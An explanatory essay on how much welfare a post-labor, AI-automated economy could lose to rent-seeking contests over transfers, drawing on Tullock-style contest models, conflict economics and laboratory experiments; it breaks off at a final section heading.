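# How much welfare a post-labor society could lose to competition over transfers

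## Why income could depend on politics when labor earns little

In a post-labor economy, wages are a small share of income because machines do nearly all productive work. No country is close to having such an economy. Economists study the possibility because artificial intelligence (AI) might bring it about, and most of their work concerns how such a society should collect taxes and distribute what the machines earn. If most people's livelihoods depended on basic incomes, public dividends, tax rules or grants of capital, they would have a reason to spend time and money on influencing those arrangements. The theory of rent seeking, which dates from the 1960s, covers such spending, and in some of its models people use up as much as the income they compete for is worth.

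### How full automation could shrink the labor share

National income goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own machines, buildings, land or software. In rich countries the owners' part, the capital share, has fluctuated between 20 and 40 percent, according to Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They use the example of hammers and hands to explain why this share has not kept growing as capital accumulated. A worker gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the hands that can use them earn more. Inputs that need each other like this are called complements. As long as workers and machines are complements, accumulating machines raises wages.

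That changes if the machines stop needing the hands. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out the mechanism with a small model. Output depends on physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and on a cognitive input S, the instructions that operate the machines. People supply some of the instructions (H) and AI supplies the rest:

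S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The weight β reflects the importance of human work, and ω measures how easily AI replaces it. People and AI are complements if ω is below zero and substitutes if it is between zero and one. If each input earns roughly what it contributes, people receive the fraction βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω) of all pay for cognitive work. As AI input grows relative to human input, this share rises if ω is negative and falls if ω is positive. With equal weights and 100 times as much AI input as human input, people receive about 91 percent of the pay if ω is −0.5 and about 9 percent if ω is 0.5. At 10,000 times the human input, the figures are about 99 percent and 1 percent.

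Growiec and colleagues apply this to three situations. While AI remains a tool in people's hands, the labor share stays well above zero. If AI can perform some essential tasks alone but not others, workers move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, and the labor share again settles at a positive level. The labor share tends to zero only when AI can perform every essential task. The share of income going to hardware owners then tends to one, because AI software can expand to use all the computers and robots that exist, making hardware the bottleneck.

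Who owns capital matters a great deal. Human labor is spread evenly, since "everyone has exactly one brain", as Growiec and colleagues put it, whereas a family can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half holds about half of its wealth in real estate, mostly homes, which add little to automated production.

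Growth alone would not support these households. In the simulated economy of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with few assets consume less. People with no capital and no labor they can sell have to live on transfers from others, and for a large part of a population, those transfers in practice come from the state.

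The state would need a new source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from taxing labor, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one. They expect consumption taxes to replace labor taxes in a post-labor economy. Governments would then have to decide who pays taxes and who receives transfers at the same time.

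### Where the premise could fail

Forecasts for the next few years stop well short of an economy in which labor earns little. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. On the most extreme path, labor's share of income drops from 60 to 45.2 percent, and capital income ends up 81.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The State of AI reports these figures from the technical report. That is a very large shift in four years, but wages would still make up nearly half of income. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's economists, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

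Some work may also stay scarce permanently. Korinek and Lockwood note that people may keep wanting certain goods and services from other people, however capable machines become. One important bottleneck of this kind is enough to keep the labor share up. Trammell and Patel accept that the share could even rise in that case, though they think this is unlikely to last. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes their forecast of a zero labor share and separates the questions it depends on, such as how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

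Labor's share of income can fall without total wages falling. If the share went from 60 percent to 6 percent while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would be unchanged. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income collapses on the way to full automation only if a stated condition holds, and the outcome depends on the cumulative gap between the displacement of workers and the forces that make them more productive. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, likewise find that automating every task does not by itself determine whether all national income flows to owners of capital, and they derive a condition that does.

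If nearly everyone already owned a decent portfolio when machines replaced most labor, people would live on dividends, and politics would matter to them roughly as it matters to shareholders now. Judging by the American figures, ownership does not seem to be spreading that widely on its own. A law could spread it, as proposals for universal basic capital would, but income would then depend on a political decision at least once, when the law assigns the holdings.

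The post-labor premise therefore holds only if AI can do essentially everything, wages fail to keep up, and capital stays concentrated. None of these conditions looks far-fetched, and the size of any loss depends on how fully each one holds.

### Transfers, rents and theft

A transfer moves income from one person to another without producing anything, as a pension or a burglary does. A rent is income above the minimum needed for a resource to be supplied. An investor who would have built a data center for a 6 percent return but receives 10 percent earns a rent of 4 percentage points. Korinek and Lockwood call the other 6 the normal return. By this definition, which implies no blame, an unconditional basic income is entirely rent because the recipient supplies nothing in exchange.

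Rent seeking means spending time or resources to win or defend a rent without adding to output. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, distinguishes it from ordinary profit seeking, in which a firm spends money on a better product and its customers also gain. Deadweight loss, by contrast, is the value lost because a tax or transfer changes behavior, as when a worthwhile machine goes unbuilt because of a tax on machines.

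Until the 1960s, when economists studied government or a monopolist moving money from one group to another, the only cost they usually counted was deadweight loss, and their estimates of it were tiny. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), by the American economist Gordon Tullock, lists two such estimates for monopoly in the United States, 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. Tullock had tried to explain why these figures were so small in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), and he found an explanation by considering theft.

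Suppose a burglar steals $1,000 in cash. The theft moves money from the householder to the burglar and leaves total income unchanged. But the burglar bought tools and spent evenings watching the street, the householder had paid for locks and an alarm, and other burglars spent just as many evenings and found nothing. All that labor and equipment could have been used to produce something. In *Rent Seeking*, Hillman and Long (2017) stress that this loss comes before the theft, while nobody yet knows which thief will succeed. Posner (1974) distinguishes it from deadweight loss in a footnote to *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*. If a thief carries off three radios and drops one on the way out, the broken radio corresponds to the deadweight loss.

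The same reasoning applies to any income that people can win by effort. In Tullock's example, a firm will spend $99 to secure a monopoly profit of $100. Its books then show a gain of only $1, so a statistician who looks only at profits concludes that monopoly hardly matters. In *The Cost of Transfers*, Tullock (1971) applied the point to government redistribution, which economists had regarded as costless to society as a whole. He argued that where transfers are likely, people will invest in getting them, or in preventing them if the money is their own. The economist Anne Krueger named this behavior "rent seeking" in 1974. Hillman and Long observe that the waste can occur even when no rent exists, as long as people believe that political influence can obtain one.

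Some of the money spent in such a contest is transferred rather than lost. Tollison points out that a bribe is itself a transfer, so it doesn't make society poorer in the way that a lobbyist's working time does. He is also wary of counting every lock as waste. A lock is a sensible purchase where burglars exist, and its cost is a loss only if some feasible arrangement would let people do without it. The same test applies to politics, because collective decisions require some spending on persuasion.

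### Four premises and a formula

Applied to a post-labor society, the argument needs four premises:

1. Political decisions settle who receives most income.
2. Effort can change those decisions.
3. People spend heavily on trying to change them.
4. What they spend has valuable other uses.

If all four premises hold, a rich society could waste a large part of its income, but each premise can fail separately. If private ownership were widespread, politics might not determine most income. A basic income that nobody could change would come from politics but give people nothing to compete for. People may also spend little on competing for transfers even when the stakes are high, and Tullock noted that he saw less rent seeking than the theory predicted. The premise that lobbyists' time has other uses can fail for a reason specific to a post-labor society, because society loses less from an hour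 of lobbying when the lobbyist would otherwise have produced little.

Public pensions in the United States are among the largest transfers. They take from the young and give to the old, and well-organized retirees press for more. Yet in his 2003 essay, Tullock judged their total social cost "comparatively small" despite the size of the transfer, because all of the old were once young and the young expect to be old.

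A simple identity keeps these matters apart:

loss as a share of income = s × c × d

The politically allocated share, s, is the fraction of national income that political decisions distribute. The contestable share, c, is the fraction of that income that effort could still redirect. Together they determine the prize, V, the amount contestants compete for. The dissipation rate, d, is the value of the resources used up in the contest divided by V. In line with the premise about other uses, those resources are valued at what they would have produced elsewhere.

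As an illustration, suppose national income is $100, s is 0.7, c is 0.2 and d is 0.5. Politics allocates $70. Law or habit protects four-fifths of that, which leaves a prize of $14, and the contest consumes half the prize. The loss is $7, or 7 percent of income. Because the three terms multiply, cutting c from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the loss below 2 percent with s and d unchanged, while setting both c and d to 1 raises it to 70 percent. The prize and the spending must also cover the same period. A group that expects to keep a transfer for twenty years may spend several years' worth of payments to win it, which would look irrational in a single year's accounts.

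The formula leaves out some costs, including deadweight losses, slower growth and worse policy. Slower growth could matter more than anything the formula includes, because an economy that grows one percentage point a year more slowly ends up about a quarter smaller after thirty years. As an example of worse policy, Hillman and Long repeat Tullock's case of bus drivers on nearly empty routes. Paying the drivers to stay at home would be cheaper, but voters would notice, so the government hides the favor by running the buses.

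### Lost income and lost welfare

Lost income is an imperfect measure of lost welfare. Some of the resources used in a contest give people pleasure. Tollison notes that when a lobbyist takes an official to dinner, the dinner's value to the official is subtracted from the social cost. National accounts also miss some losses. If a person without a job gives up free evenings to defend a benefit, they lose leisure, but measured income stays the same because they produce no less than before. The effect on welfare also depends on who bears the loss. A seven percent loss spread evenly across a wealthy society is an annoyance, but the same sum could ruin people with no other income if it were all taken from them.

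The identity measures a loss against what the society could have had, so a loss does not necessarily leave people worse off than they are today. A society with ten times today's income that wastes 30 percent of it still has seven times today's income. In general, if income grows by a factor of G, waste leaves average income below its starting point only when it exceeds 1 − 1/G of the total, which is 90 percent for a tenfold increase. If income grows by only a third, wasting a quarter of the total cancels the gain.

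## How much of a prize a contest consumes

The illustration that produced a loss of 7 percent assumed a dissipation rate of 0.5. In their early work, Tullock, Krueger and Posner assumed a rate of 1. Assuming a rate of 1 is convenient because researchers can often estimate a prize's value but can rarely observe everything people spend to win it. Kahana and Klunover (2014), in *Rent Seeking and the Excess Burden of Taxation*, note that empirical studies usually make the same assumption. Contest theory instead derives the rate from the number of contestants, what each has at stake and the rule that picks the winner. The resulting rates range from almost 0 to slightly above 1.

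### A lottery with tickets for sale

Tullock published the standard model in 1980. Hillman and Long compare it to a lottery in which spending buys tickets. Suppose n contestants compete for a prize V and contestant i spends x_i in money and time. The contest success function gives i's chance of winning:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly the outcome responds to spending. If r is 0, everyone has the same chance of winning whatever they spend. If r is 1, a contestant who accounts for a third of all spending has a one-third chance. As r becomes very large, the highest spender becomes almost certain to win.

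Each contestant maximizes the expected gain, p_i V − x_i, taking the rivals' spending as given. Spending another dollar pays until the extra chance of winning is worth exactly one dollar. Writing T for the sum in the denominator, this first-order condition is:

V × r x_i^(r−1) × (T − x_i^r) / T² = 1

If the contestants are alike, they all spend the same amount x in equilibrium, where no one can gain by changing only their own spending. T is then n x^r, and the condition shrinks to V r(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1. Solving for x gives what each contestant spends, and multiplying by n gives the total:

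spending by each contestant = r(n − 1)V/n²

total spending = r(n − 1)V/n

If the prize is 100 and r is 1, two contestants spend 25 each, or 50 together, so d is 0.5. Each expects to gain 25. Neither can do better while the other spends 25, since raising spending to 36 or lowering it to 16 reduces the expected gain to 23. Ten contestants spend only 9 each, but 90 together, and each expects to gain just 1. Halving r halves the spending in both cases.

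The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and about 1.11 for ten. Above that ceiling, each contestant's expected gain, V/n − r(n − 1)V/n², is negative, so any of them would do better by spending nothing. With ten contestants and r equal to 2, for example, the formula gives total spending of 180 on a prize of 100. Tullock's 1980 paper contained such examples, but *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) points out that he knew they could not be equilibria. Above the ceiling, contestants vary their spending at random, and Hillman and Long report a proof that expected total spending still never exceeds the prize.

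If the contestants value the prize equally and one of them always wins it, their total spending equals the prize minus their combined expected gains. In the lottery for a prize of 100, two contestants spend a total of 50 and expect a combined gain of 50, while ten spend a total of 90 and expect a combined gain of 10. The dissipation rate is therefore below 1 only to the extent that contestants expect to profit from competing.

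### When the highest spender wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins and everyone loses what they spent. No fixed level of spending can be an equilibrium. If the prize is worth 100 and a rival spends 60, spending 61 wins it. If the rival spends 100, the best reply is to spend nothing, but then the rival could have won with 1.

Hillman and Samet showed that contestants have to randomize how much they spend. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each picks an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Spending x then wins with probability x/100, a chance worth x, so every amount breaks even on average. With n contestants and a prize of V, each spends no more than x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). A contestant who spends x therefore outspends all n − 1 rivals with probability x/V, and again breaks even on average. Since nobody expects a profit, expected total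 spending equals the whole prize for any number of contestants from two up.

This is an average, and single contests can differ widely from it. Two contestants might spend a total of 5 or 195. With ten contestants, each spends 10 on average, but a given contestant spends less than 0.2 half the time and occasionally spends a huge amount.

Hillman and Samet add that contestants in a war of attrition, where the winner is whoever holds out longest, also together spend the full value of the prize on average. Requiring a minimum outlay reduces spending only slightly. If two contestants for a prize worth 100 must spend at least 20 or stay out, each stays out one time in five, and expected spending falls from 100 to 96 because nobody claims the prize 4 percent of the time. A ceiling reduces spending more. If neither contestant may spend more than 20, a result reported by Hillman and Long implies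 that both spend exactly 20, for a total of 40.

### Unequal stakes

A contest consumes the largest share of the prize when the contestants are evenly matched. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) covers contestants who value the prize differently. Suppose winning is worth 100 to one person and 20 to another. In the lottery with r equal to 1, total spending is the product of the two values divided by their sum, 2,000/120, or 16.7. The person who values the prize at 100 spends 13.9 and wins five times in six.

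In the all-pay auction, the contestant with 20 at stake never spends more than 20, so the other has no reason to go higher. The high-stakes contestant spends a random amount between 0 and 20, with every amount equally likely, and averages 10. The low-stakes contestant spends nothing four times in five, otherwise picks from the same range in the same way, and averages 2 overall. Total spending averages 12. Letting the highest spender win therefore doubles the waste between equals, from 50 to 100, but reduces it between these two because it discourages the weaker contestant more.

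Discouragement also keeps some people out altogether. In the lottery, a person stays out if their stake is no larger than what the others already spend in total. If two people each have 100 at stake, they spend 50 in total, so any number of onlookers with stakes of 50 or less spend nothing. Hillman and Riley offered this to explain why so few people compete for political influence and why they spend so little relative to the prizes.

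Redistribution can raise the stakes above those in these examples, because the losers may have to pay for the winner's prize. Suppose two people contest a rule that will move 100 from the loser to the winner. Each will end up 100 richer or 100 poorer, so each has 200 at stake. Putting 200 into the lottery formula in place of V gives total spending of 100, the entire sum transferred. The total is the same with more contestants if the losers split the bill equally. If the tax also costs the loser 10 in deadweight loss, the stake becomes 210 and spending rises to 105. Hillman and Samet mention a 1986 model by Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz in which spending exceeds the prize for this reason. The prize no longer caps spending because a taxpayer who stays out of the contest still has to pay.

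### Open entry

In the examples with equal stakes, contestants in the lottery keep some profit because their number is fixed. Suppose instead that anyone can join by paying a fixed cost F, such as the expense of hiring a lawyer or founding an association. With r equal to 1, each of n contestants expects to gain V/n² before paying F. People keep joining until that gain falls to F, which happens at about √(V/F) contestants.

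Their entry costs add up to nF, which at that point equals V/n. They spend V − V/n within the contest, so the total is V. For a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 1, ten people enter, paying 10 in total to enter and 90 to compete. If entry costs 4, five people enter and pay 20 and 80. A higher entry cost reduces the number of contestants and the spending within the contest, but total entry costs rise by as much as that spending falls.

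The result is only approximate because contestants come in whole numbers. If entry costs 12, a third contestant would expect to gain only 11.1 before that cost and so would stay out. The two who do enter use up 24 in entry costs and 50 in the contest, leaving 26 as profit. An entry fee paid to the treasury, like a bribe, is a transfer rather than a loss.

Arye Hillman and Eliakim Katz showed in 1984 that, in a wide class of contests, total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows. Tullock's formula is an exception when r is below 1, because total spending then approaches only r times the prize. With open entry, the costs of entering make up the difference. If r is 0.5, the prize is 100 and entry costs 1, about 51 people enter, and together they spend about 49 in the contest and 51 on entry.

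Real political contests are seldom so open. Hillman and Samet list connections, special knowledge and the advantages of incumbents among the reasons the number of contestants stays small. Contestants also tend not to know how many rivals they have. Hillman and Long report that if r is below 1, this uncertainty lowers total spending compared with a contest in which the number of contestants is known and equal to the expected number. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models people who overestimate the effect of their own effort, and finds that more overconfidence always brings in more contestants and that spending can exceed the prize.

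### Groups and free riding

Most political benefits go to groups. When a legislature raises pensions, every pensioner gets the increase, including those who never wrote a letter or paid dues to an association. Each member of a group therefore has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others.

Suppose two groups of a million people each compete in the lottery, and winning is worth $100 to every member of the successful group, so the prize is $100 million. A member who spends a dollar bears the entire cost but counts only their own $100 as the gain from winning. In equilibrium each group spends a total of $25, the same amount one person with $100 at stake would spend. The two million people together spend $50, or one two-millionth of the prize. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* (Ursprung 1990) showed that total spending in contests of this type is less than the average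 individual's stake, however large the groups' combined gains.

If stakes differ within a group, only the member with the most to gain spends anything. If one member of each group had $1 million at stake, total spending would rise from $50 to $500,000. Members with large stakes can therefore keep a contest going on behalf of many others who spend nothing.

Hillman and Long note that these results depend on every hour of effort costing the same. If the first few minutes cost a person almost nothing, everyone contributes a little and larger groups exert more effort, but the total cost can still be tiny. For example, if each member's cost rises with the square of their effort, each group of a million puts in a thousand times as much effort as a lone contestant would, but the cost to all two million people is about $25.

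Some groups can enforce contributions, for instance by making dues compulsory or denying services to people who don't pay. If both groups can make everyone contribute, each behaves like a single contestant with $100 million at stake and spends $25 million. That is only $25 per member, but it raises the dissipation rate from practically zero to 0.5. Economists often assume that organized industries can get their members to contribute and that consumers can't. In a society that lives on transfers, the waste would therefore depend heavily on whether recipients belong to organizations that can collect from them.

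### Risk and divided prizes

The calculations so far assume that people are risk-neutral, caring only about average gains. Most people would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing, and Hillman and Samet proved that such caution keeps expected total spending in the all-pay auction below the value of the prize, however many people compete. For two contestants who value that gamble at $38 and have constant absolute risk aversion, so that their caution does not vary with their wealth, Hillman and Samet's formula gives expected total spending of about $84 on a prize of $100.

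In the lottery, the effect of risk aversion on spending is less certain. Spending an extra dollar makes losing more painful, which discourages a cautious person, but it also makes losing less likely, which encourages them. Hillman and Katz found in 1984 that spending falls as risk aversion increases if people have constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption under which they risk the same fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Kahana and Klunover note that the effect is ambiguous in general.

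Political decisions often end in compromise, with each side getting part of what it wanted. If contestants receive shares of the prize in proportion to their spending, risk-neutral people spend just as much as they would if one winner took it all, since a 30 percent share of 100 is worth as much to them as a 30 percent chance of 100. Risk-averse people no longer face a gamble, so any reduction in spending that came from their caution disappears. Dividing a prize reduces waste only if the shares respond weakly to spending, which is the same as a low r. When r is zero, the shares are equal whatever anyone spends.

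### What people do in laboratory contests

Researchers have tested the lottery model many times in laboratories, where they can observe every dollar spent. Each participant, usually a student, receives a budget, decides how much to spend on the contest, and keeps the rest. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that average spending across 30 such experiments was 72 percent above the model's equilibrium. In some of the experiments, participants lost money on average.

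*Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest experiment with 336 students. Groups of four competed for a prize of 100, which they shared in proportion to their spending. In equilibrium, each participant would spend 18.75, for a group total of 75. After each round there was a one-in-ten chance that a newcomer would replace one of the four. When chance decided who left, participants spent 27.5 on average, or 110 per group for a prize of 100, which is close to the average of earlier experiments. When the lowest earner had to leave, participants spent 25.4 on average. The difference was not statistically significant over all rounds, but it was when the researchers excluded the first three replacement cycles.

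Why people overspend is still in dispute. Sheremeta describes four explanations:

- People enjoy winning. Some participants spend money even in a contest with no prize, and those people also spend more when there is one.
- They make mistakes, and a large budget leaves plenty of room for mistakes on the high side.
- They want to earn more than the others. If three contestants in the Duffy experiment spend 18.75 and the fourth raises their spending to 25, the fourth person's gain drops from 6.25 to 5.8, but each rival's drops to 4.3.
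- They are impulsive, as measured by a test that tempts people into quick wrong answers.

Part of the overspending seems to come from how experimenters describe the game. *That's the ticket* compares the usual instructions, which give the odds as a formula, with a raffle in which each penny buys a numbered ticket. Participants spent an average of 51.7 with the formula and 40.7 with the raffle, against an equilibrium of 30, so the raffle cut the excess roughly in half. The cause matters for welfare because overspending is a smaller loss when people enjoy competing than when they are confused.

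*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reanalyzes 39 results from the 30 experiments in Sheremeta's sample. Each additional contestant was associated with about 21 percentage points more overspending. People who played only once overspent by 45 percentage points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents. Overspending also rose with participants' budgets until the budgets reached about 1.4 times the prize, then fell. The paper acknowledges that it could not weight the studies by precision, as a proper meta-analysis would. All seven results from one-time games come from the United States.

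In politics, losers usually care who beats them, which may reduce overspending. *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* (Kovenock, Song and Trevisan, 2026) compared two three-person contests with identical equilibria. When losers had no stake in who won, participants spent more than the equilibrium amount, as usual. When losers did have a stake, total spending was not statistically different from the equilibrium.

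The theory predicts the direction of effects better than the level of spending. According to Sheremeta, experiments confirm that total spending rises with the number of contestants, that weaker contestants hold back against stronger ones, and that people try less hard when luck matters more. The theory's main failure is in group contests, where participants overspend even more than they do as individuals, and larger groups tend to win even where free riding should stop them. That is a reason to doubt the one-two-millionth figure, though no laboratory group comes near the size of a national class of pensioners, and loyalty to a few teammates may not extend to a million strangers. Because experimenters recruit the contestants and give them money to compete with, the results show how hard people compete once they are in a contest but are little evidence of how many would join one.

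### What moves the dissipation rate

The rate approaches 1 when nobody can expect to profit from competing. This happens under open entry, whatever the value of r, and also among a fixed number of evenly matched rivals if the highest spender wins. Grants, licenses and appointments come close to these conditions when they go to whoever lobbies hardest. The rate rises further when the losers have to pay for the prize, and when contestants overspend, as they do in laboratory experiments.

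The share of a prize that a contest consumes falls toward 0 if spending barely affects the outcome, if one side has far more at stake than the rest, or if the benefit goes to a large class of people who cannot make each other contribute. This suggests that contests over different decisions about the same transfer program could consume very different shares. A higher basic income for everyone benefits even people who did nothing to obtain it, so few would campaign hard for it. A supplement for a small profession gives its members much more reason to organize, and a discretionary grant for individuals gives each applicant a private prize to compete for.

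Open entry cannot eliminate every advantage. In the lottery with r equal to 1, a contestant with 100 at stake and a single rival with 20 at stake spend a total of 16.7. If entry is free, facing a hundred such rivals instead of one would raise the total only to just under 20.

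## What competition costs when human work has little market value

People compete for political favors with time as well as money, by filling in forms, writing letters, attending hearings and marching. In a post-labor society, that time would produce little elsewhere. But in the lottery model, the society would lose almost nothing by letting its members lobby all day only once they run out of hours, and only if they cannot send machines to compete in their place.

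### Paying in hours

Suppose contestants can compete only by spending hours, each worth w dollars, and that r is 1, so a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of all the hours spent. A person who spends h hours gives up wh dollars. This is the lottery from before with spending measured in time, so the total value spent is still V(n − 1)/n, and dividing by w gives the hours:

total hours = V(n − 1)/(nw)

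If 100 people compete for $1 million, they use up $990,000 worth of time whatever the value of an hour, because they spend proportionally more hours when each is worth less. At $50 an hour, they spend 19,800 hours in total, or 198 each. At $5 an hour, they spend 198,000 hours, or 1,980 each, which is roughly a full-time job for a year.

As the value of an hour falls, people spend more hours competing, and the two effects cancel until people run out of time. If nobody can spend more than 1,000 hours on the contest, the limit binds once an hour is worth less than $9.90, and below that the loss shrinks in proportion to the value of an hour. At $5 an hour, all 100 people reach the limit and together spend 100,000 hours worth $500,000, or half the prize. At 50 cents an hour, the same 100,000 hours are worth $50,000, or 5 percent of the prize.

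The output a whole economy can lose to human lobbying is similarly limited. If machines can take over the jobs people leave at about the same cost, the loss cannot be much more than total wages. With wages at 6 percent of income, the loss is at most about 6 percent of income, however large the transfers are.

### Leisure and computing power

An hour can stay valuable after wages collapse because people also enjoy free time, and richer people will usually give up more money for it. One common assumption is that satisfaction depends on the logarithms of consumption and free time. The dollar value of an hour is then proportional to consumption divided by free time. Take a worker who has 3,000 free waking hours a year and values one of them at $20. If automation multiplies their income by ten and frees another 2,000 hours, an hour becomes worth 20 × 10 × 3/5, or $120, even if no employer would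 pay $5 for it. Each of the 100 contestants then spends only 82.5 hours, which is within the time limit, and their combined time is again worth 99 percent of the prize. If income halves instead, with the same extra free time, an hour is worth $6 and contestants would want to spend more hours than the limit allows.

Human lobbying therefore reduces welfare least when the people doing it are poor. When they are well off, lobbying mainly uses up their leisure, and the formula s × c × d leaves out that loss of welfare.

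Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, show that wealth lowers the marginal cost of effort but also the marginal benefit of the prize. Which effect is stronger depends on the type of contest, so their results don't support a general claim that the rich lobby more.

Contestants may not need to use their own hours at all. An AI agent can research a case, draft a petition and answer follow-up letters, using computing power, or compute. People can buy as much compute as they can afford, but compute used to draft petitions can't be used to design drugs. In the example with hours worth $5, each person would like to spend $9,900 but runs out of time at $5,000. If a dollar of compute is as effective at persuading officials as a dollar's worth of time, each person buys another $4,900 of compute, and total spending returns to $990,000. With hours worth 50 cents, compute accounts for $940,000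 of that total.

As human work loses its market value, the cost of the contest can shift from people's time to machine output. Cheaper AI would not reduce that cost as long as r and the number of contestants stay the same. Contestants would use more letters as letters became cheaper, just as they use more hours when hours become cheaper.

### Producing or taking

In the lottery, the size of the prize doesn't depend on how hard people compete for it. It does in another group of models, developed by Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, Herschel Grossman, Minseong Kim and others. In these models, people divide their resources between producing and taking, so the more they devote to taking, the less they produce and the less there is to take. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this work, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) trace the idea to a 1954 model by the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

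In a simple model, two people could each produce 50 by working full time. They pool what they produce and struggle over it, and each gets a share equal to their share of the total time spent struggling. In equilibrium, both spend half their time on the struggle, so total output is 50 instead of 100. Higher productivity doesn't reduce the time spent struggling, because it raises the amount there is to take and the output a person gives up to take it in the same proportion.

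Now add machines that produce M without human help, and let the two people struggle over that as well. If b is what a person can produce by working full time, each spends this fraction of their time on the struggle, up to a maximum of 1:

g = 1/2 + M/(4b)

| Machine output (M) | Time spent struggling | Actual output | Potential output | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
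| 50 | 75% | 75 | 150 | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 900 | 100% | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

As machine output grows, the two people at first shift time from work to struggle, and the economy keeps losing half of what it could produce. Once machines produce as much as the two people could, both struggle full time. After that, the share lost falls because the work they give up is a shrinking part of what the economy could produce. This decline assumes that people can use only their own time in the struggle. If each controls half the machines and can also use them to struggle, the loss returns to half of potential output.

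In these models, the less productive of two people gets the larger share of output because they give up less by fighting. If one is four times as productive as the other, the less productive one spends twice as much time fighting and gets two-thirds of the output. By the same logic, people without useful work would have an advantage over anyone whose time was still valuable, but not over an owner who can send machines to fight instead.

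All of this describes anarchy, in which everything is contestable. Grossman and Kim weight the defender's effort by φ and the attacker's by 1 − φ. For a fixed prize V and r equal to 1, each side spends φ(1 − φ)V. With equal weights and a prize of 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50. If φ is 0.9, each spends 9, for a total of 18, and the defender wins nine times in ten. Fairly secure property rights can therefore prevent most of the waste, even if courts sometimes get cases wrong.

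### Booms that favor capital

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, study what happens to such conflict when an economy gets richer in ways that favor capital over labor. Their economy has two productive industries, one more capital-intensive than the other, and an unproductive sector that takes a fraction of everyone's income. They mainly have crime and civil war in mind, though they note that the sector could also represent rent seeking. Workers move into it until it pays the same as a job, which gives the condition:

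A(L_A) = wL_A / (rK + wL)

L_A is the amount of labor spent on taking, and A(L_A) is the fraction of output it captures. K and L are the economy's total capital and labor, w is the wage, and r here is the return on a unit of capital. The right-hand side is what the takers could have earned in production, as a share of the income the economy would have if everyone worked in production. In equilibrium, the share of potential income lost therefore equals the fraction of output taken.

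In one numerical example, the economy has 100 units each of capital and labor, and A(L_A) is L_A/(150 + L_A). If a unit of capital earns 0.6 times the wage, 10 of the 100 units of labor go into taking, and the economy loses about 6 percent of its potential income. If capital earns 0.9 times the wage, 40 units go into taking and the loss is 21 percent.

A boom in the capital-intensive industry produces this change. As that industry expands, the labor-intensive one shrinks and releases more workers per machine than the growing industry can absorb. Wages fall, while the amount worth taking grows. Dal Bó and Dal Bó give an example in which better technology in the capital-intensive industry increases conflict so much that even the owners of capital are worse off. They also cite a study of Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who found that conflict rose when the price of coffee, a labor-intensive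 crop, fell and when the price of oil rose.

The model does not cover full automation, but the condition suggests what would happen. As w approaches zero, everyone moves into taking. After that, no more workers can join, so the loss no longer has to equal the fraction taken. In the numerical example, 100 units of labor would capture 40 percent of output. If their wages would have made up only 6 percent of potential income, the economy would lose only that 6 percent, leaving aside any destruction, even though all labor would go into taking.

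The results hold only if taking is more labor-intensive than the economy as a whole. In an economy that uses almost no labor, a protest march certainly meets this condition, but lobbying by AI agents may not. If it doesn't, a fall in wages would give people no extra reason to lobby this way, though each additional agent would still use compute that could have produced something.

Falling wages also weaken the remedy that Dal Bó and Dal Bó propose, a subsidy for productive work funded by a tax on capital. They find that the subsidy reduces conflict because only people who work receive it, but when wages are close to zero, a 10 percent wage subsidy is too. A lump-sum payment, such as a basic income, doesn't reduce conflict in their model, since people keep it whether they produce or take. That result assumes workers don't value leisure. If they did, a basic income would make their time more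 valuable to them, and they would spend fewer hours on conflict.

### AI agents as claimants and lobbyists

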